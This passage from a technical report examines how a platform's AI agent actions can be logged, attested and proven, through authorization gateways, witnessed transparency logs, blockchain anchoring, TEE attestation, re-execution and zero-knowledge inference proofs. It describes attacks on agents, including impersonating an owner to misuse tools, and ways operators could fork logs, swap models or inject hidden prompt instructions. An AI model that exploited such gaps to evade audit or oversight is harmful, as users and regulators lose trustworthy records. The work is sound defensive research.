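2. The gateway checks the tag, rejects messages more than 300 seconds out of date by default, and records whose message is active in the session.
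3. The agent asks to use a tool and gives the number of the active message.
4. The gateway decides whether that user may do that, under rules the agent can't read or change, and logs the decision.
5. If the tool needs a password, the agent refers to it by name, and the gateway inserts it only after allowing the request.

The agent's software holds a token that identifies it to the gateway, but the token never represents a user. Someone who stole it would also need the number of a recent message, and could then do only what that message's sender was allowed to do. On Harbour, no human message triggers the hourly welcome likes, so they would have to run under one of aiAuthZ's "system" identities, which would need its own narrow permissions.

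Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 language models. Models that completed the set refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the gateway stopped the remaining attempts. This was almost certain in advance because the gateway's rules forbade that caller to use those tools. A comparison on nine case studies tested the keys more directly. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked the details of each action but not who had asked for it blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as the owner and used tools the owner was allowed to use. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the comparison tests parts of one design rather than rival products.

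The gateway holds a copy of each user's key, so a tag would not convince a court that the user rather than Harbour wrote a message. For that, users would need to sign with private keys that the gateway doesn't have. Kodathala acknowledges that an intruder who takes over the gateway defeats the whole design.

### When users sign their own posts

Bluesky comes close to giving users such keys. It runs on the AT Protocol, a set of open rules that lets people move their accounts between servers. In *Authenticated Transfer Repository and Synchronization* (2025), Bluesky developers Holmgren and Newbold specify how servers store and distribute each account's data so that others can verify it.

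Each account has a repository, a tree of its posts, likes and follows. When the user posts, the server that hosts the account adds the post and signs the tree's new root with the account's signing key. Cirrus' *Identity and your signing key* explains that any program receiving the update can check the signature against the public key in the account's identity document, and that the network rejects any update that fails this check.

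Under this system, a company that only displayed a post could not change its wording without breaking the signature. Reddit's chief executive, who altered users' comments in 2016, would have needed their signing keys to do so without breaking the signatures. Bluesky's servers hold users' keys "custodially", according to *Migrating User Handles and PDS on Bluesky with AT Protocol’s Decentralized IDs*, which reproduces an explanation by Bluesky's team. The team thought most people would be too likely to lose a key or have it stolen, and that a password they can reset by email is more familiar. This is reasonable for most users, but it means Bluesky's servers could post or like in a user's name with a valid signature.

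Users can add a rotation key, which controls the identity document. With this key and a backup, they can move to another server and replace the signing key without the old server's help, according to AT Protocol's *account recovery* guide. Older Bluesky documentation describes a recovery key that can override the signing key within 72 hours.

In *Rotation Key Census, December 2025*, Rob (2025) checked 4,093,781 recently active accounts on Bluesky's servers and found that only 157, or about one in 26,000, had a rotation key of their own. Bluesky used the same two rotation keys for all the accounts. In *rotation keys and signing keys*, a note on another server program, nel.pet warns that stealing a shared rotation key would compromise every account on the server.

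The server signs posts even for the 157 users, whose extra key only lets them take the account elsewhere if they object to something it signed. Rob also found 997 accounts on servers with one active user, and most of those users probably control their signing keys.

Keys held on users' phones would stop a platform from forging its users' posts, and the signatures would be useful evidence in a dispute over who wrote a post. They wouldn't expose an undeclared account like "Nina Walks", because Harbour would have created both the account and its key.

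### One company, two valid logs

A log's operator creates a split view by showing different people different versions of the log. Suppose an advertiser has paid Harbour for likes. An employee tells "Nina Walks" to like the advertiser's post, and the log records this as entry 5 of 8. A journalist has a leaked copy of the employee's message and would notice if the entry were wrong. A regulator has no copy of the message, so Harbour prepares a second version of the log for her.

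| | The journalist's log | The regulator's log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 4 | Original | Identical |
| Trigger in entry 5 | Staff command | Hourly schedule |
| Entries 6 to 8 | Original | Same actions |
| Root after eight entries | e09b…58 | 7d21…c4 |
| Harbour's signature on the checkpoint | Valid | Valid |
| Inclusion proofs | Pass | Pass |
| Consistency proof from entry 4 | Passes | Passes |

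Neither reader can find anything wrong. Each log is complete in itself, and the next day Harbour adds the new entries to both and sends each reader a consistency proof for her own version. In the Agent Flight Recorder tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, hash chains and Merkle trees alone also detected none of the forked logs.

The attack fails as soon as the regulator and the journalist compare roots. They would then hold two checkpoints for the same eight entries, both signed by Harbour but with different roots, which is very hard to explain as a software fault. If one checkpoint covered eight entries and the other nine, they could ask for a consistency proof, and Harbour could not produce one. But the two may never speak to each other, and an ordinary user checking a single like won't contact them both to compare roots.

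### What a witness checks

A witness is an independent party that makes that comparison for everyone. It remembers the last checkpoint it signed for each log and countersigns a new one only if the new log contains the old one unchanged. It does not need the entries, so it learns nothing about users' messages. Under the *tlog witness* specification, the log sends each new checkpoint with a consistency proof and receives a cosignature in return.

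Suppose that a university acts as a witness and has already signed Harbour's checkpoint for four entries:

1. Harbour sends the journalist's checkpoint, for eight entries with root e09b…58, and a valid consistency proof from the fourth entry.
2. The university checks the proof, signs the checkpoint and stores its size and root.
3. Harbour sends the regulator's checkpoint, also for eight entries but with root 7d21…c4.
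4. The university compares the two roots, refuses to sign and can publish both checkpoints as evidence.

The regulator's checkpoint now lacks the university's signature. This protects her only if her software requires that signature. According to *tlog cosignature*, a companion specification, readers can guard against split views by checking for enough witness signatures before they trust an inclusion proof. Harbour shouldn't choose which witnesses count, because it could list three of its own subsidiaries.

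A witness's first signature provides no evidence about a log's history, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint for comparison. Witnesses also don't judge the entries, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out. If Harbour had shown everyone the version with "hourly schedule", the university would have signed it. *Transparency Logs*, also from transparency.dev, warns that people often do some of the necessary checks and then believe they have verified everything.

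### How many witnesses have to cheat

With a single witness, Harbour needs to corrupt only that one, and readers can't confirm new checkpoints if the witness's computer breaks down. Most designs therefore use several witnesses and accept a checkpoint once a certain number have signed it. A simple majority is a weak threshold, even though it is the obvious choice.

In January 2025 Rasmus Dahlberg proposed requiring signatures from eight of fifteen witnesses on the mailing list of the log project Sigsum. Niels Möller replied that an attacker who controlled the log would need to corrupt only one witness to create a split view. The attacker shows one version to seven honest witnesses and another to the remaining seven. Each group signs the version it sees and the corrupt witness signs both, so each version gets eight valid signatures.

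In general, if there are n witnesses and each version needs k signatures, the two versions need 2k signatures in total. An honest witness signs only one version, so n honest witnesses would supply at most n signatures. The other 2k − n must come from witnesses who sign both versions, so at least that many must cheat.

| Signatures required | Witnesses who must cheat | Witnesses who can be offline |
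|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 of 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 7 |
| 11 of 15 | 7 | 4 |

In another message on the Sigsum list, Möller recommended requiring signatures from more than two-thirds of the witnesses. The number of witnesses who must cheat to split the log is then always larger than the number that can fail without stopping it. He noted that a log needs at least four witnesses to meet this standard and still survive the loss of one.

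A higher threshold makes the log easier to stop. Under the 11-of-15 rule, five witnesses could halt all new checkpoints by refusing to sign. A company that disliked scrutiny might not object, so Harbour should have to explain any long gap between checkpoints.

Dahlberg (2025) answered that the eight-signature rule was meant for users who verify an entry, and that a monitor, a program that watches the whole log, should behave differently under the same rule. That seems right, because a monitor could ask all fifteen witnesses for their latest checkpoints and would see the split even though each version had enough signatures. But someone has to run the monitor, and Harbour must not be able to control which witnesses the monitor can reach.

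The arithmetic also holds only if the witnesses are independent. If one company writes the software for all fifteen, one bad update could corrupt them together. Möller argued for the simple majority on these grounds, because an attacker who could subvert one of those devices through its updates could probably subvert them all. A rival platform, a newspaper, a university and a consumer group would be better witnesses for Harbour than four cloud companies that sell it services.

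### Timestamps and blockchains

Instead of using witnesses, Harbour could send its checkpoints to a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time. RFC 3161 is the usual standard. A stamp from Tuesday noon shows that the checkpoint existed by then, so Harbour can't write it on Wednesday and date it Tuesday. But the authority doesn't compare checkpoints, so it would stamp both the journalist's version and the regulator's version even though they differ.

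A public blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain and that no single company can easily rewrite. Publishing a log's root there is called anchoring. If everyone knows which account Harbour uses, the journalist and the regulator can look up the same root. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the first root published for a batch as the real one and any later root for the same batch as evidence of misbehaviour. With anchoring on, their system detected every forked log in their test, because the second version didn't match the published root.

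| | Witnesses | Timestamping authority | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The new log extends the old one | The checkpoint existed by a certain time | Harbour published this root by a certain time |
| Exposes a split view | Yes, unless enough witnesses cheat | No | Yes, if all readers check the same account |
| Who checks that the log only grows | The witnesses, before signing | Nobody | Anyone who compares the published roots and obtains the proofs |
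| What readers must trust | Enough of the witnesses | The authority | The blockchain keeps running and nobody rewrites it |
| Agreement needed beforehand | Which witnesses count | Which authority counts | Which account is Harbour's |

Some services, such as OpenTimestamps, use a blockchain only to prove that a hash existed by a certain date. A reader who receives one proof can't see which other hashes Harbour submitted, so Harbour could obtain proofs for both versions.

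Anchoring is cheap on a second-layer network, which handles transactions and then settles them on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that it costs $2.30 per 100,000 events when each published root covers a batch, or epoch, of 100 events. They measured the computing work on a test network, then calculated the cost using assumed fees and an assumed price of $2,500 for one unit of Ethereum's currency.

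| Events per epoch | Time between anchors, at one event a second | Second-layer cost per 100,000 events | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $4.59 | $13,770 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 500 | about 8 minutes | $0.46 | $1,377 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Making the epochs ten times longer cuts the cost to a tenth, because each anchor costs the same however many events it covers. But it also gives someone who controls the log more time to rewrite the latest entries before their root becomes public.

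For Harbour's billion likes a day, anchoring every 100 likes would cost about $23,000 a day. At the same assumed fees, one anchor a minute would cost about $3.30 a day but leave a minute in which to cheat. One anchor an hour would cost less than six cents a day, or about $165 a day on Ethereum itself.

Readers need the entries and the proofs as well as the anchored root. The entries and proofs are not on the blockchain, so Harbour could withhold them. It could also delay an awkward anchor.

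Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is worth the trouble when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper when they have. A regulator could tell Harbour which witnesses to use. Witnesses are therefore the better main safeguard for a platform, because they check, before anyone relies on the log, that its earlier entries haven't been changed or removed. A daily blockchain anchor would be an inexpensive extra in case too many witnesses were corrupt.

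### What Certificate Transparency has achieved

Certificate Transparency is the best evidence that public logs can work on a large scale. It began after the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates. Google launched the first log in March 2013.

In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by a subsidiary of the security company Symantec. The count of certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge eventually reached 187. From June 2016 Google's Chrome browser required Symantec to log every new certificate, and in April 2018 Chrome extended the requirement to all issuers. Apple's Safari has a similar rule, and Firefox introduced one on desktop computers in February 2025.

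By July 2026, one of these logs, Nimbus2026, contained about 5.5 billion entries and was growing by about 610,000 an hour, according to Cloudflare. Harbour's billion likes a day would come to almost 42 million an hour, roughly 68 times as many. The witnesses' workload would hardly change, since they handle only checkpoints, but anyone who wanted to monitor the entries would need much more equipment.

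Certificate Transparency owes much of its success to browsers, which show a warning page when a website's certificate lacks proof of logging. This gives issuers a strong reason to log everything. Harbour usually has no such outside enforcement, because its own app is the only one that could refuse to show an unlogged like.

Certificate Transparency worked for years without the full protection against split views that its designers had discussed. Jan_Zerebecki (2021), a reader of the technology site LWN, noted in *Transparency* that Trillian, Google's log software, did not yet protect against them. Requiring several logs makes a split view harder to arrange, but a platform that runs the only log of its own actions lacks that safeguard.

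A log can fail even when its operator is honest. In 2021, one bit changed in the hash of an entry in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, before the log signed a root that covered the entry. Nobody could then recompute the signed root from the entries, and DigiCert couldn't correct the hash without breaking its guarantee that the log would never change. It had to close the log and start another. IPng Networks, which runs several certificate logs, lists one as retired because of a bug in the log software TesseraCT.

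To outsiders, such a fault can look just like tampering, so Harbour would need to plan in advance to sign a final checkpoint, keep the damaged log available, explain the fault and open a new log under the same witnesses. The Yeti failure caused websites little trouble because browsers expect each certificate to appear in more than one log. Harbour would be wise to keep a second log too.

### The witnesses available in 2026

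The software and specifications for witnesses exist, but few of the witnesses are ready for serious use. In April 2026, Google listed one witness for development and one for staging, the last stage of testing, and said it was still preparing the production version. IPng Networks and a small company called Geomys also offer testing and staging witnesses. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that no alarm will wake an engineer if it stops.

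Witnesses may also lack independence from one another. The ArmoredWitness network has 15 purpose-built devices with open-source hardware and software, held by trusted people around the world. But one Google team operates the project, and transparency.dev counts all 15 as a single "reputational unit", meaning that their credibility depends on one organisation.

Sigsum published its first set of production rules with three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that all three have the same parent company. The project plans to add more independent witnesses.

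These witnesses were built for software releases and website certificates, but their checks work on any log in the right format, and one checkpoint a minute from Harbour would be a light load. It would be harder to find seven or ten organisations independent of Harbour and willing to keep a small server running for years. A regulator could run one itself and pay a university and a consumer group to run two more.

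## Proving that the named model produced the post

The log entry for reply 77204, which told a user when the last ferry leaves, lists harbour-large, build 4.2.118, as the model. The entry would pass every check of its signatures and checkpoints even if a cheaper model had written the reply or an employee had typed it.

Companies that sell access to AI models sometimes run something other than what they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (Gao et al., 2026) reports that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave replies that did not statistically fit the weights Meta had released. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. A mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, but some of the 11 may have compressed the model to save money or set it up badly. Harbour would have the same reason to save money.

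Three methods can tie a reply to a model: attestation by special hardware, re-execution by an auditor, and zero-knowledge proofs. All three require Harbour to publish a commitment to harbour-large's weights, such as their hash, before any dispute. Otherwise Harbour could pick whichever weights fitted the reply.

### Published prompts

A company can also publish its system prompt, as xAI does for Grok. This shows readers the instructions the company claims to use, but they can't verify from a GitHub page that its servers use them. The company could run a different prompt, or other code could add instructions later, as happened to Grok in July 2025.

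If the log has a separate hash for the prompt, readers can hash Harbour's published prompt and compare the two. A match shows only that Harbour's log and published prompt agree. Showing that the model received that prompt requires other evidence.

### Attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, so that even an administrator should be unable to read or change what runs there. Harbour could use one for the ferry reply as follows:

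1. Harbour publishes the program that runs harbour-large and adds its hash to a public list of approved builds.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The signed statement is the attestation.
4. The program generates the reply and signs it, along with the hashes of the weights, instructions and context. Its signing key exists only inside the environment, and the attestation covers the matching public key.
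5. A checker verifies both signatures and looks for the measurement on the public list.

Attestation adds little computing work because the model runs much as it normally would. But the measurement may cover the program without covering the weights, which are often a separate, very large file. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, describes Modelwrap, a system that binds the server to a public commitment to the weights so that customers can check the model on each request.

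Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best-known deployed example. Apple promised in 2024 that devices would send data only to servers that could attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison 2024). The list is an append-only log, and outsiders can use the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check its consistency, download each release and run it on their own Macs. A measurement taken at startup would miss any software added later, but according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers cannot load extra software while running.

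Meta's Private Processing uses similar hardware to summarise WhatsApp messages. The user's phone compares the server's measurements with a third-party ledger before sending anything, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* names Cloudflare as the ledger's operator.

Both companies built these systems to keep users' requests private. The phone checks the server during the conversation and can refuse to continue. Someone who reads a public reply a month later can't run that live check, so Harbour would have to store the attestation with the log entry.

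### How a valid attestation can mislead

Before Private Processing launched, auditors found 28 problems in it, eight of them high-severity, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). In one, the system loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used the file to run extra code, and the attestation would still have been valid. On Harbour, the same mistake could let an employee add an instruction to the prompt without changing the measurement.

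The attestation also contained no timestamp or random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one environment once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* also reports that the servers running the language models did not verify the attestation from their Nvidia chips, and that outsiders could not rebuild the software images to check them. Without rebuilding the image, a researcher who reads harmless source code cannot tell whether it produced the program that the hardware measured.

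Before launch, Meta fixed 16 problems completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to the implementation rather than the hardware approach, and says that full reproducibility remains difficult. This is encouraging for a company that wants sound attestation, but a dishonest company could leave such a gap on purpose.

The hardware has weaknesses too. Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, SecurityWeek reports. An attacker with those keys could also undermine Nvidia's attestation and run AI software outside the protected environment. The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server, which would stop most hackers but not Harbour's managers, who own the building.

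It would therefore help to put the attested servers in somebody else's data centre. Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, though it did so to run more demanding models. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, an append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the system, and attestation for the most sensitive components depends on at least two independent vendors. Stealing one vendor's key would not be enough to forge the attestation for those components.

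### Running the model again

In re-execution, an auditor gives the logged input to the committed model and compares the result with the published reply. For reply 77204, she needs harbour-large's weights, the full instructions, the thread, the two search results, the settings and the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). She checks what Harbour gives her against the hashes in the log, then runs the model on a machine she controls.

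This requires at most about one extra run for each reply she audits, and none for the others. The main drawback is that she needs access to the weights, which Harbour won't want to hand over, and to the input, which may include users' private messages.

Even if Harbour is honest, the text the auditor generates may differ from the original. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, then either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Logging the seed lets the auditor repeat the random draws, but rounding may still differ between her run and the original.

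Computers store most decimals approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, adds thousands of numbers for each result. The order of addition can depend on the software and on how many requests the chip is handling together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may change too. *DiFR* (2025) reports a test in which a Qwen3 model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input, with no random sampling.

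#### Making every run identical

Engineers can make the arithmetic give the same result on every machine. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn's Judge* (2026), an industry blog post, reports that a system called Verde does this across Nvidia and AMD chips.

Another option is to use only whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, built an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. It generated text as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version when handling one request, and at 79% of that speed with 32 requests at once. But it chose the same top token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions in a test text. Harbour would therefore have to run the integer version for its users as well, since an auditor who used it to check replies from the original would find frequent mismatches.

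#### Allowing small differences

An auditor can instead accept small differences. She gives the model the published reply one token at a time and checks whether it could have chosen each token with the logged seed. Because she continues from the published text, one mismatch doesn't affect the later checks. In the *DiFR* tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens of output were enough to detect, almost perfectly, a model compressed to 4 bits. The ferry reply might have only 20 tokens, so she would need about fifteen such replies for the same amount of evidence.

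The tolerance could also let a small but important edit go undetected. Suppose an employee changes the ferry's departure from 22:40 to 21:40, and only one token changes. The edit could pass as a rounding difference if the model assigned similar probabilities to the two departure times, but it would stand out if the model assigned 21:40 a very low probability.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's intermediate calculations instead of its choice of words. The server stores a fingerprint of these calculations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the auditor recomputes it, allowing for small differences. The method can detect a change of model, prompt or numerical precision. It could therefore check whether Harbour's published prompt is complete, because hidden extra instructions would change the calculations.

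A fingerprint alone would not reveal that an employee had typed the reply, because Harbour could run his text through harbour-large, as an auditor does, and log the resulting fingerprint. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check computers run by strangers during the training of a model, and separately checked how the tokens had been sampled.

The INTELLECT-2 checkers could work up to 100 times faster than the machines that wrote the text. They could also check random batches without the machines' owners knowing which ones. Harbour's auditor should likewise choose replies at random, and only after a witnessed checkpoint covers them. She would probably catch someone who faked hundreds of replies but miss someone who faked one.

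### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret information behind it, which here is the model's weights. The statement is that some set of weights matches Harbour's public commitment, and that running the model with those weights on this input gives this output.

The prover first commits to the weights and the intermediate results. Random tests then let the checker detect a wrong result without repeating the whole calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and a small example shows how such a test works. Suppose Harbour claims that A × B = C:

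```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

1. The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 5).
2. She multiplies B by r and gets (40, 54), then multiplies A by that and gets (148, 336).
3. She multiplies C by r and also gets (148, 336), so the claim passes.

If Harbour had written 51 instead of 50, the last step would have given (148, 341). Multiplying two large n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but this test takes only 3n². A false C would pass for very few choices of r, provided Harbour couldn't predict r.

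In real proofs, a related technique called sumcheck lets the checker test the result without having the matrices. The random numbers come from a hash of everything the prover has already committed to, so Harbour can't choose them to suit a false claim. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later. Solberg calculates that a false statement has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of passing on each attempt.

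These systems prove exact relations between whole numbers, so most of them need an integer version of the model. Proofs therefore have the same compatibility problem as exact re-execution.

#### From ranking algorithms to language models

In 2023 Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed using such proofs on Twitter, which had just published much of its ranking code but not the trained weights. Twitter would commit to the weights and, without revealing them, prove that a tweet's score came from the ranking model. ZKAudit, a 2024 paper that Kang co-wrote, extended the idea to proofs about how a company had trained a model and to audits of its hidden data. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed proving a model's test results and then checking that the model in use was the one tested. The paper demonstrated the method on small models, including transformers,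 the type of network behind today's chatbots.

The largest model in the newer work is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic proved the model's output with FlashProve, a research prototype released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100, a data-centre GPU, can process about 110 tokens a second. That figure is for requests proved in batches. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that a single request takes 58.8 seconds.

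In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) produced proofs for complete replies from smaller models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | About 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds for both models |
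| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | About 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds for both models |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 58.8 seconds for one 1,024-token request | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |

These times are not directly comparable because the hardware, the models and the statements differ. Short replies can also take disproportionately long to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve's software on ordinary processors and needed 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 with 16 tokens, or about nine tokens a minute. Going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by only about 1.8, so a large part of the time was fixed.

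*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a method that needs less computation. The server puts the model's intermediate results in a Merkle tree and reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds and 3.4 MB of data, but can miss errors outside the paths checked.

#### What the proofs cover and what they reveal

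FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and it handles at most 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). It also requires the model to choose tokens without randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the integer version's top choice at every token. An honest company that ran the ordinary model would therefore fail the strict check. FlashProve has a more flexible check for such replies, but that check gives weaker assurance.

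Sable covers random sampling and longer texts, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights. Harbour Assistant posts about 30,000 replies a day, so if Harbour published a proof with each one, anyone could reconstruct harbour-large in about 15 hours. Sable's checker also needs the whole input. If Harbour left out a hidden system prompt, the proof would be for a different statement, so the checker would reject it.

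*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to have solved most of these problems. The system is meant to prove that a particular model produced a reply, even if the model uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and random sampling, while hiding the weights and the prompt. But Song, an independent researcher, lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for the system's main proving method as unfinished. That method took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion weights.

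### The ferry reply, checked three ways

Suppose a user missed the ferry and wants to know whether harbour-large really gave the time in reply 77204.

| | Attestation | Re-execution | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | The signed reply, the attestation and the list of approved builds | The weights, full input, settings and seed | The proof, the input, the reply and the commitment to the weights |
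| What she learns | An approved program produced this text | The committed model would produce this text, or something very close | The committed model's integer version produces this text |
| Extra computing | Little | At most about one run per audited reply | Roughly 40 to 95 times a normal run |
| How it can fail | Code or data escapes the measurement, or someone extracts the hardware's keys | The tolerance hides a small edit, or nobody selects the reply | Users received text from a different version of the model |

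Proving a full 1,024-token request with FlashProve's batches takes about nine seconds of GPU time. If all of Harbour Assistant's replies were that long, four H100s could prove 30,000 a day. The proofs would take up about 560 GB, more than Harbour's entire log of a billion likes. Harbour might be able to afford this for one assistant account, but it could not afford to prove every model decision on the platform.

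Attesting every reply and re-running a random sample looks like the most practical combination in 2026. Attestation provides some evidence for each reply with little overhead, and the reruns can reveal faults in the attested software or keys. Harbour could reserve zero-knowledge proofs for disputes over important replies.

### Who wrote the prompt, and who published the reply

Kind distinguishes the integrity of the input and output from the identity of the model. A proof of inference leaves much of that integrity unproven. Suppose an employee adds this line to the instructions: "If anyone asks about ferries, recommend Northline." If the model then recommends Northline, all three methods correctly confirm that it wrote the recommendation, but none of them shows who added the line.

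A checker needs to compare the instructions in the proof with an approved version in the log, along with the entry for the person who approved it. She also needs to match the user's question to post 77198. The search results remain a weak point because a hash can show which results the model read, but not whether Harbour invented them.

The published text may also differ from the text that the proof covers. Harbour's filter removed the ferry company's phone number from the draft, so the proof covers the draft with the number, but the log's content hash covers the published version. Harbour could publish the draft and the filter's code for people to compare, but this would reveal the number. It would be better to run the filter inside the attested environment, or include it in the zero-knowledge proof, so that the output is the published text.

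Cutting a reply short can mislead readers even if no words are changed. If the model wrote "The last ferry leaves at 22:40, except on Sundays" and Harbour cut everything after the time, the shorter text would still be a genuine beginning of the model's reply. Sable prevents this by proving that the model stopped where the posted reply ends. Solberg notes that FlashProve would accept the shortened version.

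Finally, Harbour could run the model twenty times with different seeds and publish the reply it liked best, with a valid proof. Sable calculates the seed partly from a random number supplied by the person making the request. For a public reply, Harbour could calculate the seed from the user's post by a fixed rule, so each question would have only one valid draw.

The gateway can enforce these links by publishing an automated reply only if its hash matches the proven output and the instructions behind it match an approved version. Harbour also controls the gateway, so outsiders would need to repeat both comparisons. The gateway can't make these comparisons when an employee posts by hand from the assistant's account, because there is no model output to prove.

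## Keeping private messages and deleted posts out of a permanent log

An append-only log keeps every entry permanently, but some of Harbour's entries concern people who may want them deleted. One user asks Harbour Assistant in a private message where she can get an HIV test. Another deletes a post that the assistant had answered. Under the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, both can in many cases require Harbour to erase the data it holds about them. If Harbour removed their entries from the log, the log's roots would no longer match the checkpoints that witnesses had signed, and outsiders couldn't tell whether Harbour had erased the entries to protect users or to hide misconduct.

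The usual solution is to store the content outside the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder splits each event into a payload, containing the details of the action, and a small record with an event number, the payload's hash, the previous record's hash and a few plain details such as the time. Only the records go into the hash chain and the Merkle tree. The recorder encrypts the payloads and stores them separately, so Harbour could delete one without changing any root. The record would still prove that the deleted payload had existed, but nobody could recover its contents.

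### Guessing who liked a post

For short entries such as likes, a plain hash gives the content away. Suppose Harbour logged its users' likes as well as those of its own accounts, and account 2046113 liked post 60817, from a support group for people with HIV. The log contains only the hash of this line:

`like, account 2046113, post 60817`

An outsider can find out who liked the post by guessing, even though nobody can run the hash function backwards. He writes the same line with account number 1, hashes it and looks for the result in the log. Then he tries account 2, and so on. If Harbour has 50 million accounts, he needs at most 50 million attempts. A good graphics card can compute around ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so he would finish in a few milliseconds. He could also start with one person's account and try every post on the platform to find the ones that person liked.

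He doesn't even need a copy of the log, because an inclusion proof usually contains the hash of a neighbouring entry. When the new user checked the third of eight entries, Harbour sent her L4, the hash of a stranger's action.

Adding fields to the log line slows the attacker only a little. If the line included the time to the millisecond, and Harbour published a checkpoint every minute, he would have 60,000 possible times to try for each account. He could try all three trillion combinations in about five minutes. Encrypting the content doesn't help either, because he attacks the hash, not the encrypted copy. The Flight Recorder hashes the unencrypted payload, so it has the same weakness whenever the payload contains nothing hard to guess.

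### A secret random value for each entry

Harbour can prevent this by hashing each like together with a random value, called a salt, that it keeps secret:

c = H(s ‖ m)

Here m is the line above, s is the salt, and c is the value that goes into the log. c is a commitment. It hides the like, but Harbour can't later claim that it stood for a different like, because Harbour would have to find another salt and line with the same hash. All salts should have the same length. Otherwise, Harbour could move characters between the salt and the line without changing the hash.

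The salts must be random, at least 128 bits long and never reused, according to OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective disclosure mechanics*, which cites an IETF standard for digital credentials. An outsider who guessed the right account and post would still have 2¹²⁸ possible salts to try, which would take about 10²¹ years at ten billion a second.

Harbour needs a separate salt for each like. If it used one salt for the whole log, it would have to reveal that salt to the first user who wanted to check her own like, and she could then guess everyone else's likes. At a billion likes a day, separate salts take up 16 GB a day, compared with 512 GB for the log itself.

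If the user later withdraws her like and asks Harbour to erase it, Harbour deletes the salt and its copy of the like, but the commitment stays in the tree.

| | Before the deletion | After the deletion |
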